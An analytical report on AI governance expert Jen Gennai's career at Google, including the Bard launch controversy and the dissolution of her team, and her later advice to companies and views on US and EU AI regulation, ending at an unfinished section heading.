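# Jen Gennai's views on AI governance and regulation since leaving Google

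## Who is Jen Gennai, and what worked and failed in Google's approach?

Jen Gennai is an adviser on AI governance who founded Google's Responsible Innovation team, which checked the company's AI projects against its published ethical commitments. She now works at T3, a London-based consultancy that sells AI risk, assurance and training services. Compliance Week's *Boards eager for AI adoption, but governance lags* gave her title there in January 2026 as partner and head of responsible AI and AI risk management. AI governance means the roles, rules and checks an organisation uses to decide which AI systems to build, buy, release or stop. Most of the arguments about Gennai's years at Google concern stopping AI systems.

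Companies want this kind of advice because their boards are in a hurry to adopt AI. In a survey of more than 190 compliance professionals by Compliance Week and the company konaAI, 63 percent said the order to implement AI came from the board or the top executives. Nicodemus's *What, exactly, do we want AI to do in our organizations?* describes a conference in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, on 28 and 29 January 2026, where Gennai gave a keynote to more than 100 senior compliance executives. "There is a lot of movement but a lack of AI governance," she told them. Someone who has built a review system inside a very large company obviously appeals to that audience, so it matters how well Gennai's system worked.

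She came to the job from Trust and Safety, the part of Google that deals with abuse of its products and harm to users. She told HubSpot, the software company, in an interview that she had led Trust and Safety's user research team and another called User Advocacy. According to a Stanford Law School speaker profile from her Google years, she began working on algorithmic fairness at the company in 2014 and founded an "Ethical ML" (machine learning) team before Responsible Innovation.

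She moved from Google to T3 sometime between January 2024 and April 2025. Chen (2024), in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, reported on 1 February 2024 that she had left the Responsible Innovation team, apparently in January. She may have stayed at Google after leaving the team, so January 2024 is the earliest likely date for the move. The notes to Leading Transformational Change's *Jen Gennai* (2025), a podcast episode of 9 April 2025, link to T3's website. The Berlin conference re:publica (2024), held in May 2024, still billed her as leading Google's team, but its text matches her Google profile almost word for word, so the organisers had probably copied an old biography.

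### The AI Principles and who wrote them

Google published its AI Principles in 2018. They set out seven objectives, among them that AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe and answer to human control. After these came four kinds of application that the company said it would not design or deploy, which Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reprints:

- technologies that cause, or are likely to cause, overall harm
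- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help to injure them
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

The harm pledge was weaker than it looks, because Google would still go ahead despite a material risk if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The company also reserved the right to change its commitments, noting that "this list may evolve".

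There are two accounts of where Google's AI principles came from. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), by the US privacy group EPIC, traces them to the 2018 outcry over Project Maven, a Defense Department contract that Google then chose not to renew. According to *Jen Gennai*, a Google staff profile, she co-authored them in 2017. Both accounts can be true if drafting was already under way and the protest pushed Google to publish the principles and add explicit limits, but that is a guess.

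Gennai most likely co-authored Google's original AI principles, possibly in a leading role, rather than writing them alone. The notes to Women in Product's *Product Rising*, a podcast that interviewed her on 28 April 2026, describe her as "drafting" the principles, as if alone, but the next sentence calls her "part of the effort". Google credits her with co-authoring them alongside a multidisciplinary group of experts. Stanford Law School also uses "co-authored", as does her T3-era speaker profile, Sessionize's *Jen Gennai*, where she had good reason to claim more. HubSpot's interviewer called her the lead on co-writing and publishing them, and Gennai replied modestly that she had been "getting to inform the scope and definition" of the document.

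### How a project review ran

Gennai told HubSpot that her team handled day-to-day operations and "initial assessments", and included user researchers, social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, lawyers and former diplomats, some of them part-time. She avoided calling it the ethics team because people differ on what is ethical and she did not want to imply that colleagues were behaving unethically.

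By 2023 a review had roughly these stages, going by Google's progress update for that year:

1. A product team's early design enters the company's pre-launch process, which compares it with legal requirements, emerging legislation, technical standards and the AI Principles.
2. Reviewers make a risk assessment, a structured judgement of who the system could harm, how badly and how likely that is. They look harder at some fields, such as health, finance, employment and biometrics, and Google brings in outside experts on human rights where it thinks this appropriate.
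3. They match each risk to a remedy. This may be a safety filter, further training of the model, a rule about permitted uses or a clearer explanation to users.
4. Before a major launch, testers feed the system malicious or accidentally harmful inputs to see whether the remedies hold. Privacy and security checks belong to the same process.
5. Senior managers oversee the new and emerging issues.

Google is clearer about the parts than about their order, and some of them probably ran side by side.

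In one case from the same document, reviewers considered tools that generate photorealistic images of people. The tools could produce deepfakes and misinformation, but they could also help small businesses and independent creators make professional-looking material cheaply. Google decided to make the technology available with strict testing, filters and other guardrails. The reviewers were negotiating the terms of a release, which, by Google's account, was what reviews normally involved.

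Google more than doubled its reviews in 2023, to over 500, most of them about putting generative AI models into products and features. It drew on feedback from more than 1,000 employees in 39 countries and regions, and over 20,000 staff had completed a game-like exercise that tested their recall of the principles. The workload and reach were respectable, but judging the reviewers' power would require a count of the projects that a review delayed or killed.

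### What she says about it now

Most of her later reflections are reported in other people's words. The hosts of the two podcast interviews, from April 2025 and April 2026, summarise the conversations in their published notes, and such summaries are weaker evidence than quotations.

On what worked, the host of Leading Transformational Change lists "the importance of early ethical considerations". A team that asks who could be hurt while the product is still a sketch can drop a feature or pick different data, rather than adding a filter and a disclaimer two weeks before launch. Google's process in 2023 did look at early designs, so her advice matches the company's stated practice. The Women in Product notes also list a segment on "working cross-industry to up-level the market", straight after the one on how the principles came about. The idea is presumably that shared practice raises standards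 across the industry, which helps because a company that slows down alone can lose ground to a rival that does not.

The closest thing to a failure in either set of notes is the "internal pushback" that a host said in 2025 she had to navigate. It is unclear from the notes whether she overcame it. The emphasis was different in the HubSpot interview, which she gave while she worked at Google. There she described pushback from external stakeholders, and praised her staff for turning up despite "the scrutiny, the pushback, and the suspicions of our motivations". She was proudest of having argued for the team and built it from scratch, with a governance structure that let ordinary employees take a critical look at their own work. Her own account of these successes therefore dates from her time as a Google employee, and the only evidence of difficulties inside the company is the host's paraphrase.

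The notes to both podcasts include no comment from Gennai on the Bard launch, the break-up of her team or the rewriting of the principles. The evidence on those events comes from reporters, Google and its critics.

### Bard

In December 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's senior leaders declared a competitive "code red" and became more willing to take risks. HR Reporter's *Google workers question ethics of Bard chatbot* attributes this account to a Bloomberg investigation based on current and former employees. One employee told Bloomberg that the leaders thought the public might forgive a product's shortcomings as long as Google called it an "experiment". That month, Gennai called her team together and told them they might have to make some compromises.

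Bard was Google's answer to ChatGPT. In February 2023, a Google worker wrote to an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch," and scores of colleagues agreed, according to Digital Trends' account of the Bloomberg investigation. Bloomberg reported that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her own team had found that the chatbot was not ready. Google launched it that month. SiliconANGLE's *Google employees say Bard AI was pushed out despite ethical flaws* (2023) summarised Bloomberg's story on 19 April, the day it was published.

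Gennai replied, in Bloomberg's report, that a group of senior leaders had judged a limited, experimental launch appropriate. Her reply is largely compatible with the employees' account. Her team made initial assessments and senior management ranked above it, so she could have set aside her reviewers' conclusion even though others decided whether to launch. But if her reply is accurate, she played a smaller part in the launch. A firm "no" from her would have gone to the same executives who had declared the code red, and they could have launched anyway, though her support for the reviewers' finding might have influenced them.

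The review work did change the product. In tests, Google found situations in which people could mistake Bard for a human, and it limited the chatbot's use of personal pronouns and its claims to be human. These limits were a real safeguard, but a modest one compared with the decision about whether to release Bard at all.

Google promised in 2021 to double its staff studying the ethics of AI. Two years later, employees who spoke to Bloomberg said those staff were "disempowered and demoralized", and that managers had told them "not to get in the way" of the generative AI tools in development. These employees were unhappy enough to talk to a reporter and may not be typical, but their account fits the sequence of events.

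### The break-up of the team and the end of the pledges

Google broke up its Responsible Innovation team in early 2024, in a reorganisation that WIRED revealed. About 90 percent of the staff moved to trust and safety, and the rest stayed where they were. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* places trust and safety within the company's global affairs division. Gennai and a colleague, Sara Tangdall, left the team in the same month. Digital Watch calls Gennai's departure sudden and reports that it left employees doubting whether Google could keep its promise to develop AI responsibly.

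Chen summarizes the split as "emphasizing Google's dedication to ethical AI practices", which is more a sentiment than a reason. Google gave a proper rationale in its progress update for 2023, although for changing the reviews rather than the team. It wrote that AI was entering all its products, so it was folding AI reviews into enterprise risk management, the general process a large company uses to track what could go wrong. It expected this to let the work grow and to help it comply with new laws. The argument has some force, because a small specialist group whose caseload has just doubled will become a bottleneck, and product teams learn to avoid bottlenecks. But the change leaves nobody whose main job is to apply the principles.

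A year later, on 4 February 2025, Google published a new version of the principles without the list of applications it would not pursue. The company now promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" (SiliconANGLE, 2025), meant to keep its work in line with what users want, its responsibilities to society and generally accepted norms of human rights and international law. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified the change by arguing that companies, governments and organisations with shared values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security" (Fortune, 2025).

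Critics objected that the new wording was vague. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new mention of human rights almost meaningless. Senator Markey's office (2025) released a letter of 19 February asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for written answers about what the company would and would not now build. On the text alone, the critics have the stronger argument. Both versions mention international law and human rights, but the 2018 version ruled out technologies whose purpose breached them, whereas the 2025 version lists them among several things to "align with". Without a prohibited category to point to, a reviewer has to weigh benefits against risks in every case, which is a harder argument to win and gives products with a large commercial upside an advantage from the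 start.

### Could a reviewer inside Google stop a launch?

The Bard episode invites the objection that an internal reviewer cannot stop a launch that executives want. Reviewers work for the people they review, and those people can overrule them, reorganise them or rewrite the standard they apply. Google did all three between 2023 and 2025. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner gives a later example from outside the review system. Turner fought Google's AI deal with the Pentagon from inside the company without success, and concluded that powerful people and institutions had failed to keep their ethical promises under pressure.

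The best reply is that reviewers shouldn't be judged by whether they have a veto. Executives answer for the company, and no board would give a specialist team the final say on its main products. Reviewers can still change the hundreds of launches that no chief executive is watching, attach conditions to the few that one is watching, and tell decision-makers about the risks so that nobody can later claim ignorance. The image generators and Bard's pronouns are evidence for the first two, and Gennai's own account of Bard, in which senior leaders settled on a limited experiment, fits this pattern.

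This seems right for routine products, and it would justify the cost of the team. It is much less reassuring for the most important launches, because competitive pressure is strongest when a new system is most powerful and least understood. In the one well-documented case of that kind, the reviewers' finding did not delay the release. A written record of the risks only restrains executives if someone not involved in the decision will eventually read it.

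Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes a more formal arrangement. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of new models. It can presumably also withhold approval, which Gennai's team seems to have been unable to do, but it sits inside the laboratory that builds the models. Applications built on the models go through centralised expert risk reviews and forums of their own. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and board members of Google's parent company, Alphabet, advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

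The placement of AI safety reviewers within Google is still contentious. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that the company was moving an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, closer to its lobbying and public policy staff. Some employees feared the move would weaken the team's independence and its ability to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises a concern about access. Most of Gennai's old team had moved to the same division two and a half years earlier. The biggest change since her time is the use of outside evaluators. Before releasing Gemini 3, Google gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent firms such as Apollo Research. These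 evaluators don't report to Google's executives, but the executives still decide how to act on the findings.

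## What does she advise companies to do?

Gennai's advice responds to a mismatch between boards' interest in AI and their control over it. Appel (2026) reported on 28 January 2026, the first day of the Fort Lauderdale conference, that she described a "massive" surge of board interest in adopting AI and gaps in the guardrails. Compliance Week's *CW AI event*, another version of the report, describes the surge as being among corporate leaders generally. Gennai still encouraged her audience to go ahead, saying "these challenges are certainly worth pushing through" because the rewards can be significant.

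Surveys broadly support her. In a Compliance Week and konaAI survey, more than 83 percent of respondents said they used AI, but only about 25 percent said their organisation had a strong governance framework. Coffin's *When Boards Use AI Without Governance, Compliance Notices* cites a similar gap among directors, with 66 percent using AI tools for board business and 22 percent having formal processes for that use. All of these figures are self-reported, and each respondent decides what counts as "strong".

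konaAI's chief executive, Vincent Walden, thinks the controls are simply lagging behind a young technology. If so, part of the gap will close without much help from consultants. A Deloitte survey cited by GARP (2025), an association of risk professionals, is less comforting. Two-thirds of board members and executives had little or no knowledge or experience of AI, yet more than half thought their organisation should adopt it faster. A board in that position can't judge whether its controls are adequate, however much time it has.

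Gennai gives her fullest advice on this in the April 2026 *Product Rising* interview. Women in Product's notes on the interview contain only chapter titles and a short summary, so most of her reasons have to be inferred. Gwendoline Grollier, T3's co-founder, covers similar ground in more detail in Thumm's *Responsible AI in Practice*. Grollier's views are a useful guide to thinking at T3, but Gennai may not share all of them.

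### Harm categories and what "good" looks like

Harm categories are the kinds of damage an AI system can do, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or financial loss. Gennai spent nearly six minutes of the interview on them, though the notes don't include her list. A company would work through its own list when assessing the risks of each system. Grollier would first have the company list everywhere it uses AI, then sort those uses by risk and set the approvals, documents and controls that each risk class needs.

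A list helps because people mostly look for failures they have met before. The engineers behind a hiring tool will check whether it is accurate and whether it crashes, but may never ask whether it rejects older applicants more often. A written category for discrimination prompts them to check for that. But a list can easily turn into a form that a product manager fills in with "low risk" the night before launch. Any harm missing from the list may also get less attention than it would have without one, because a completed assessment looks thorough.

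Defining what "good" looks like means writing down which results would count as success and which would be unacceptable. For a customer service chatbot, good might mean that it resolves complaints correctly, with a limit on how often it gives wrong advice about refunds. The company should choose these measures before deployment, because afterward everyone involved has a reason to be satisfied with whatever the results are. Grollier makes a related point about measuring "impact, not just activity".

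This can go wrong if the company picks what is easiest to count, such as the number of conversations closed. Deadlines are another problem. Tonia Osadebe, who works on safety at OpenAI, was a guest in the same podcast series. According to the notes, her teams define acceptable risk together and improve systems over time rather than seeking perfection before launch. That is realistic, but if teams agree on an acceptable level a week before release, they will tend to choose the level the product has already reached.

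### An example: arrest ads on Google

The resources for Gennai's interview include a study that illustrates the purpose of a harm category. Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher, found that a Google search for her own name brought up an ad reading "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold public records but had no arrest record for her. It had one for a woman named Kristen Sparrow, but a search for that name brought up no Instant Checkmate ad.

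To find out whether this was a pattern, Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, assembled 63 first names, nearly all from earlier research on names given mostly to Black or mostly to white babies. She then looked for real people with those names, for instance by searching for a first name together with "PhD" or "MBA". This gave her 2,184 full names, which she searched for on two websites that carried Google's ads. The share of searches that produced an ad suggesting an arrest differed greatly:

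| First names | One website | The other website |
|---|---|---|
| Given mostly to Black babies, such as DeShawn, Darnell and Jermaine | 81–86% | 92–95% |
| Given mostly to white babies, such as Geoffrey, Jill and Emma | 23–29% | 0–60% |
| Dustin, given mostly to white babies | 81% | 100% |

Dustin was one of a few exceptions. The overall gap was also much smaller than for the most striking names. On the site with more ads, a Black-identifying name was 25 percent more likely to bring up an arrest ad.

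The cause of the pattern is less clear. An advertiser gave Google the names to match, several possible wordings and a bid, and Google's software chose what to show. Instant Checkmate said it had supplied the same wordings for groups of last names, regardless of first names. If that is true, the difference came from how Google delivered the ads, perhaps because its software learned which wording people clicked on for which names.

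The harm should be classified as discrimination, whatever the cause. An employer or landlord who looks up two applicants might see a hint of a criminal record beside only one of their names, and neither applicant would know. Before release, testers could have used Sweeney's method on a smaller scale by searching for two sets of names associated with different races and comparing how often the word "arrest" appeared.

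They would also need a threshold. Sweeney describes one that US regulators use for employment, under which an employer may be liable for discrimination if the ratio of a practice's effects on two groups is below 80 percent. The gap between names like DeShawn and Geoffrey would fail that test by a wide margin. The overall gap is borderline, because 100 arrest ads for one group against 125 for the other is a ratio of exactly 80 percent, and the result could change if testers counted the harmless ads instead. A team that chose its measure after seeing these results could pick the one that let it launch, which is a good reason to follow Gennai's advice to define "good" beforehand.

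Even a well-designed test might have missed the problem. If the software learned the pattern from users' clicks, the ads could have been unbiased at launch and skewed six months later, so the company would have to repeat the test on the live system. The study is also more than 13 years old. It covers ads Google delivered a year before Gennai began working on algorithmic fairness there, and it doesn't show how Google delivers ads today.

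### Slogans, training and speaking up

The chapter title's answer to whether a business should call itself "AI-first" is "Maybe not". An AI-first company turns to AI before it considers other ways of doing a job. The alternative is to start from a problem, such as slow invoices, and ask whether AI would solve it better than a simpler form or another member of staff. A company that adopts the slogan rewards people for using AI whether or not it helps, and hints to employees that they come second. Grollier adds that many leaders fear falling behind without the latest model when they have barely used the tools they already own.

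A company that hesitates may learn more slowly than a rival that commits early. Dropping the slogan achieves nothing if managers still judge staff on how much AI they use.

The longest chapter of the interview, at almost seven minutes, is about training, and her April 2025 podcast also covered "building AI literacy in organizations." AI literacy means knowing enough to use and oversee AI systems competently, and what staff and leaders need to know depends on their jobs. A recruiter should know that a ranking tool can be biased and how to overrule it, while a director should know enough to ask what was tested and what failed. Companies can't simply hire directors who already have this knowledge, because boards are struggling to recruit them, according to a recruiter quoted in Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026).

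Gennai probably stresses training because human oversight does little good if the human can't recognise a bad answer. An annual slide deck that everyone clicks through is an obvious waste of money. A course that mostly teaches prompting can fail less obviously, because people then use AI more but check it no better. Staff also need time to check AI output, which they may not have if the company has halved their team because of AI savings.

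Her last piece of advice is that "leading means building psychological safety", meaning employees' confidence that they can admit a mistake or raise a concern without being punished. A company might name someone to receive concerns, require an answer to each one and give credit to people who speak up early. Grollier suggests recognising teams whose early warning improved a product, and she warns that punishing staff for experimenting with AI leads them to experiment in secret. Employees are often the first to see a system fail, so a company that frightens them loses its easiest way to learn about failures.

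Making it safe for employees to speak up is of little use if nobody with authority has to respond. Google's employees felt free enough to criticise the Bard chatbot internally, but the company released it anyway.

### What AI does to the people who use it

Gennai's broadest argument, in the host's summary, is that governments are making progress on rules while too few people are asking how AI changes the way we think, learn and communicate. She wants companies to benefit from AI without eroding the human abilities that make those benefits meaningful. The skills listed in the notes are resilience, analytics, communication and creative problem-solving.

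One way to fill in the argument is that rules work best on harms with an identifiable victim and a moment when something went wrong, as when a rejected loan applicant complains. A junior analyst who has AI write every first draft has nothing to complain about, since each draft may be good. But five years later the analyst is supposed to supervise the AI's work and has never learned to do that work unaided. No single decision caused this harm, so an ordinary risk assessment of the drafting tool would probably miss it.

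Some evidence supports the worry. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) cites a systematic review that linked over-reliance on AI dialogue systems with weaker decision-making, critical thinking and analytical reasoning. This association doesn't show that AI caused the weakness, since people who already find such thinking hard may rely on AI more. Young people at a forum in Toronto in November 2025 raised the same concern about critical thinking and described emotional dependence on chatbots, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. Their testimony can help researchers decide what to study, but it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

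People have always handed skills over to tools, and a sceptic could say that few of us miss long division. That is a fair argument about skills nobody needs any more, but a weaker one about skills a person needs in order to notice that the tool is wrong. Gennai's list doesn't separate the two kinds very well. Almost any employer would have endorsed those four skills before generative AI existed, and a manager couldn't use them to work out which tasks to keep away from AI. It would be more useful to advise companies to have trainees do some work unaided until they can reliably catch the system's errors.

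The notes for her 2025 interview on Leading Transformational Change call trust "a core pillar of technology" and list "the future of AI-human relationships" as a topic, but don't record her position on it. Trust is only desirable where a system has earned it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues for teaching users what AI can and can't do, because they often rely on language models too much and don't know how the outputs go wrong. On that view, a course that left employees more trusting of an unreliable system would do harm.

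### Does this kind of programme work?

No published study seems to compare the harm done by AI systems at companies with and without a governance programme. Such a study would be hard to run, since companies choose their own programmes and rarely publish their failures. The experiments on individuals are more informative, but their results are mixed.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a literacy exercise in which participants role-played the training of a language model. They scored 55.22 on an overall AI literacy scale, against 51.44 for a control group. Their largest gain was in understanding data (5.51 against 4.41). The training did least on the items closest to preventing harm. Scores for AI ethics were almost identical (6.01 and 5.97), and there was no significant difference in recognising AI persuasion (5.53 and 5.42). The ethics scores were high in both groups, so there may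 have been little room to improve.

Professional experience offers only modest protection against bad AI advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), researchers gave tutors and members of the public questions about tutoring, with AI suggestions that were sometimes wrong. When participants saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the public 75.5 percent. When participants saw only the AI's reasoning, the two groups did not differ significantly. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw no suggestions did better than people who saw them.

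The experiment tested knowledge of tutoring, and a course on how AI fails would address the problem more directly. Even so, an afternoon of training probably wouldn't achieve much more than a career of experience. Changing how staff work may help more than training them, for example by having them record their own answer before they see the AI's.

### What T3 sells

T3 sells much of what Gennai recommends. Grollier lists its four main services as governance and risk, adoption, independent testing, and literacy training. T3's profile on the review site G2, *T3 Reviews & Provider Details*, also lists monitoring after deployment, "AI risk taxonomies", which are similar to harm categories, and courses for boards and staff. CPD UK lists one of T3's courses, a Responsible AI Foundation Masterclass. As a partner, Gennai presumably benefits when an executive hears her speak and decides that their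 own company needs help.

This doesn't make the advice wrong. She argued for early ethical review at Google, before she had consultancy services to sell, although she ran the team that carried out the reviews. T3 also helps clients adopt AI, so it doesn't gain from frightening them away from it. It benefits when clients believe that AI is well worth having but too risky to manage alone, which is fairly close to what she told the compliance executives in Florida.

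Buyers should therefore be most sceptical of advice about how much governance they need and whether an outside firm has to provide it. Several of her suggestions cost little, because a company can define success before a launch, drop a slogan and answer its employees' concerns without hiring anyone. Training costs more, and there is little evidence that it works, so a client would be wise to ask whether people who took the course catch more of the AI's mistakes than people who didn't.

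## How does she think AI should be regulated?

Gennai sees a use for a US federal law on AI, but the notes to her interviews don't include her reasons. Based on Women in Product's chapter times, she spent about three and a half minutes of the April 2026 interview on "rules versus principles" and another five on "how federal law could solve some problems".

### Rules or principles

A rule specifies exactly what a company must do, such as keeping a system's logs for six months. A principle sets a goal, such as avoiding unfair bias, and lets the company work out how to meet it. Inspectors can check compliance with a rule quickly, and companies know what is required of them. But a rule covers only the situations its drafters thought of, and a company can comply fully while people still get hurt. A principle can apply to a product nobody had imagined, though companies and regulators will then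 argue about what it means in each case.

This choice is separate from the one between binding law and voluntary commitments. The EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy from some systems, which is a principle backed by fines. Google's AI Principles were voluntary, and the company dropped its list of prohibited applications when it no longer wanted it, which counts against self-regulation more than against principles.

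The notes don't record whether Gennai prefers regulation to set principles or procedures. Her career suggests she would want both, since she co-wrote a set of principles and then spent years building the procedures that applied them. But this is an inference, and it doesn't show how much detail she would put into law.

### A federal law for the United States

The problem she most likely had in mind is the number of different state laws. a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* counts more than 1,000 AI bills that states introduced in a single year, and argues that a patchwork of laws would burden start-ups with costs that larger companies can absorb. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, so it has money at stake. Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, disagrees. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, he says he has seen no systematic evidence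 that state AI laws have materially slowed innovation, and argues that independent legislatures will cover more ground than a single regulator.

Gennai supports a federal law, but we can't conclude much from that without knowing whether she wants it to replace state laws or set a minimum that states could exceed. A minimum would protect people in states that have done nothing, but companies would still face a patchwork of state laws. Replacing state laws would solve that problem, but if the federal law were weak, some people would lose protections they already have.

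Congress doesn't appear to have passed a general AI law as of early December 2026. The White House published a national policy framework on 20 March, but it only recommends legislation and is not binding (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). In September OpenAI called for mandatory national legislation, according to TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026).

The states have gone further. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most powerful models. Colorado's SB 205 covers high-risk decisions such as hiring, but the state postponed its start. Courts may narrow these laws even if Congress doesn't act. *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*, from a16z, discusses all three under a constitutional doctrine that lets judges strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily. Older federal laws, including those against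 employment discrimination, still apply when a company uses AI.

### Did her views change after she left Google?

There isn't enough on record to tell. While at Google, she appeared on *How to Manage the Creation of Responsible AI Products for Billions*, a podcast from the non-profit organisation EqualAI, to discuss "how AI should or should not be regulated", according to its description, which doesn't include her answer. In April 2025 she discussed "the intersection of regulation and innovation", a topic listed for Leading Transformational Change's *The Quest for Responsible AI* (2025). That phrase is consistent with believing either that regulation stifles innovation or that customers won't buy AI they don't trust.

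Her employers' positions are clearer. In comments to the US standards agency NIST, Google (2021) called self-regulation and co-regulation "the most effective and practical" approach to a number of AI problems, within the limits of existing laws for each sector. It also wanted regulators to consider the harm that could come from not using AI. Google argued that it may be irresponsible not to use an imperfect system if it does better than current practice at a life-saving task.

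T3 Consultants sounded keener on legislation in *From Hype to Harm*, an unsigned article from early 2025, around the time of Donald Trump's second inauguration. The article calls the EU AI Act "a model for responsible AI governance" and warns that US deregulation could lead to systemic failures, such as one flawed trading algorithm disrupting a whole market. It wrongly gives December 2024 as the Act's effective date. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its first duties applied from February 2025. The mistake is awkward for T3, which sells advice on AI rules and also gains when those rules are strict.

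Gennai may not have joined T3 when the article came out, and nothing connects her to it. Google and T3 also differ less on regulation than they appear to. Google told US state legislators that it supported "risk-based, proportionate AI regulation", and the EU AI Act is based on risk.

### The EU AI Act

The Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers:

- banned practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or, with narrow exceptions, reading employees' emotions at work
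- high-risk systems, which either serve a listed sensitive area such as hiring, credit or policing, or form a safety component of a regulated product such as a lift
- systems with a duty of openness, so that a chatbot's users know they are talking to a machine and viewers know that a deepfake is artificial
- everything else, such as spam filters, with almost no new duties

General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have a separate set of rules.

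Most duties fall on the provider of a high-risk system, the company that develops it and sells it under its own name. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, check the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and assess the system against the Act before selling it. It must also monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs and tell the people affected.

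The EU has postponed most of this. On 7 May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, and Skadden's *AI Act State of Play* (2026) sets out the new dates for high-risk systems. The amendments have been in force since 27 July, according to the National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The main dates are now:

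| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans and AI literacy duties |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 (was August 2026) | High-risk systems in listed areas, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 (was August 2027) | High-risk components of regulated products |

Besides changing the dates, the Omnibus took AI-enabled machinery out of the Act's direct application, as DLA Piper explains, and it allows the Commission to limit duties that overlap with equally protective product law.

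The delay happened largely because the detailed technical standards and guidance weren't ready, according to Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026). Andrews reports in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that the Commission missed a 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. This is the choice between rules and principles again. Legislators required "appropriate" accuracy and left experts to define it in terms an engineer could test, which took longer than the law allowed.

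### The NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions. Governing means setting policies and deciding who is responsible for what. Mapping means working out what a system is for, where the organisation will use it and whom it could affect. Measuring means testing for the risks found in mapping, and managing means deciding which risks to reduce, which to accept and whether to use the system at all. NIST doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

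ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system. It covers policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and ways of correcting mistakes. Independent auditors can certify an organisation if they find that it has such a system and that the system works.

The certificate doesn't prove compliance with the EU AI Act, because the Act sets requirements for each high-risk system, while the auditors examine the organisation around it. The Act lets companies rely on technical standards, but only European ones that the Commission has formally recognised. In 2021, Google hoped that certification to international standards would help to demonstrate compliance and spare companies repeated assessments. The certificate is still useful because a certified company will have much of the paperwork ready.

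### An illustration: a CV-screening tool

The following example is invented, and it isn't Gennai's. A German retailer buys software that ranks job applicants by their CVs.

Under the EU AI Act, the tool is high-risk because it evaluates job applicants. The software company, as the provider, must carry out the testing, documentation and assessment. The retailer, as the deployer, must have a trained recruiter who can overrule the ranking, and must tell applicants that it uses the tool. If the retailer puts its own name on the software, it takes on the provider's duties as well. These rules start to apply in December 2027, but Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts decisions made solely by automated means, so rejecting everyone below a certain score without human review would be risky today.

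Suppose the retailer also follows the NIST framework. To govern the tool, it makes the head of recruitment responsible for it, with the power to switch it off. When mapping the risks, it finds that the tool could harm women, who may have more career breaks. To measure the harm, it runs old applications through the tool, which shortlists 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women. The women's rate is 70 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent threshold that US regulators use. To manage the risk, the retailer has the supplier remove career breaks from the scoring, then repeats the test.

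An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask whether the retailer had a procedure for such tests, whether it recorded the 70 percent and whether anyone acted on it. The auditor wouldn't normally rerun the ranking. A retailer with excellent records could therefore be certified even if its tool treated women unfairly, especially if it had only tested for age.

### Did she shape these frameworks?

Her Sessionize speaker profile says she "shaped major regulatory frameworks", and names the EU AI Act, ISO 42001 and the NIST framework. There is little public evidence for this. Her 2024 re:publica profile says her team made sure Google was prepared for AI regulations around the world, which is different from writing them.

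The case is strongest for NIST. Google's 2021 comments came from William Carter, a policy lead, but they describe "a central, dedicated team" that reviewed projects against the AI Principles, which was evidently Gennai's. In *Request for Information* (2022), which doesn't name her, Google commented on NIST's first draft and objected to its division of risks into technical, socio-technical and guiding principles. The final framework doesn't use that division. But Google was only one of many contributors. NIST invited speakers from Adobe, Anthropic, universities and trade associations to one workshop alone.

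No similar public record links her to the EU AI Act or the ISO standard. This is weak evidence against her claim, because ISO doesn't print its drafters' names and private advice to officials rarely becomes public. The notes to her 2025 interview mention her "advising world leaders on AI governance". She probably contributed to what Google told NIST, but "informed" would be safer than "shaped" unless she can point to something more specific.

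### The case against more regulation

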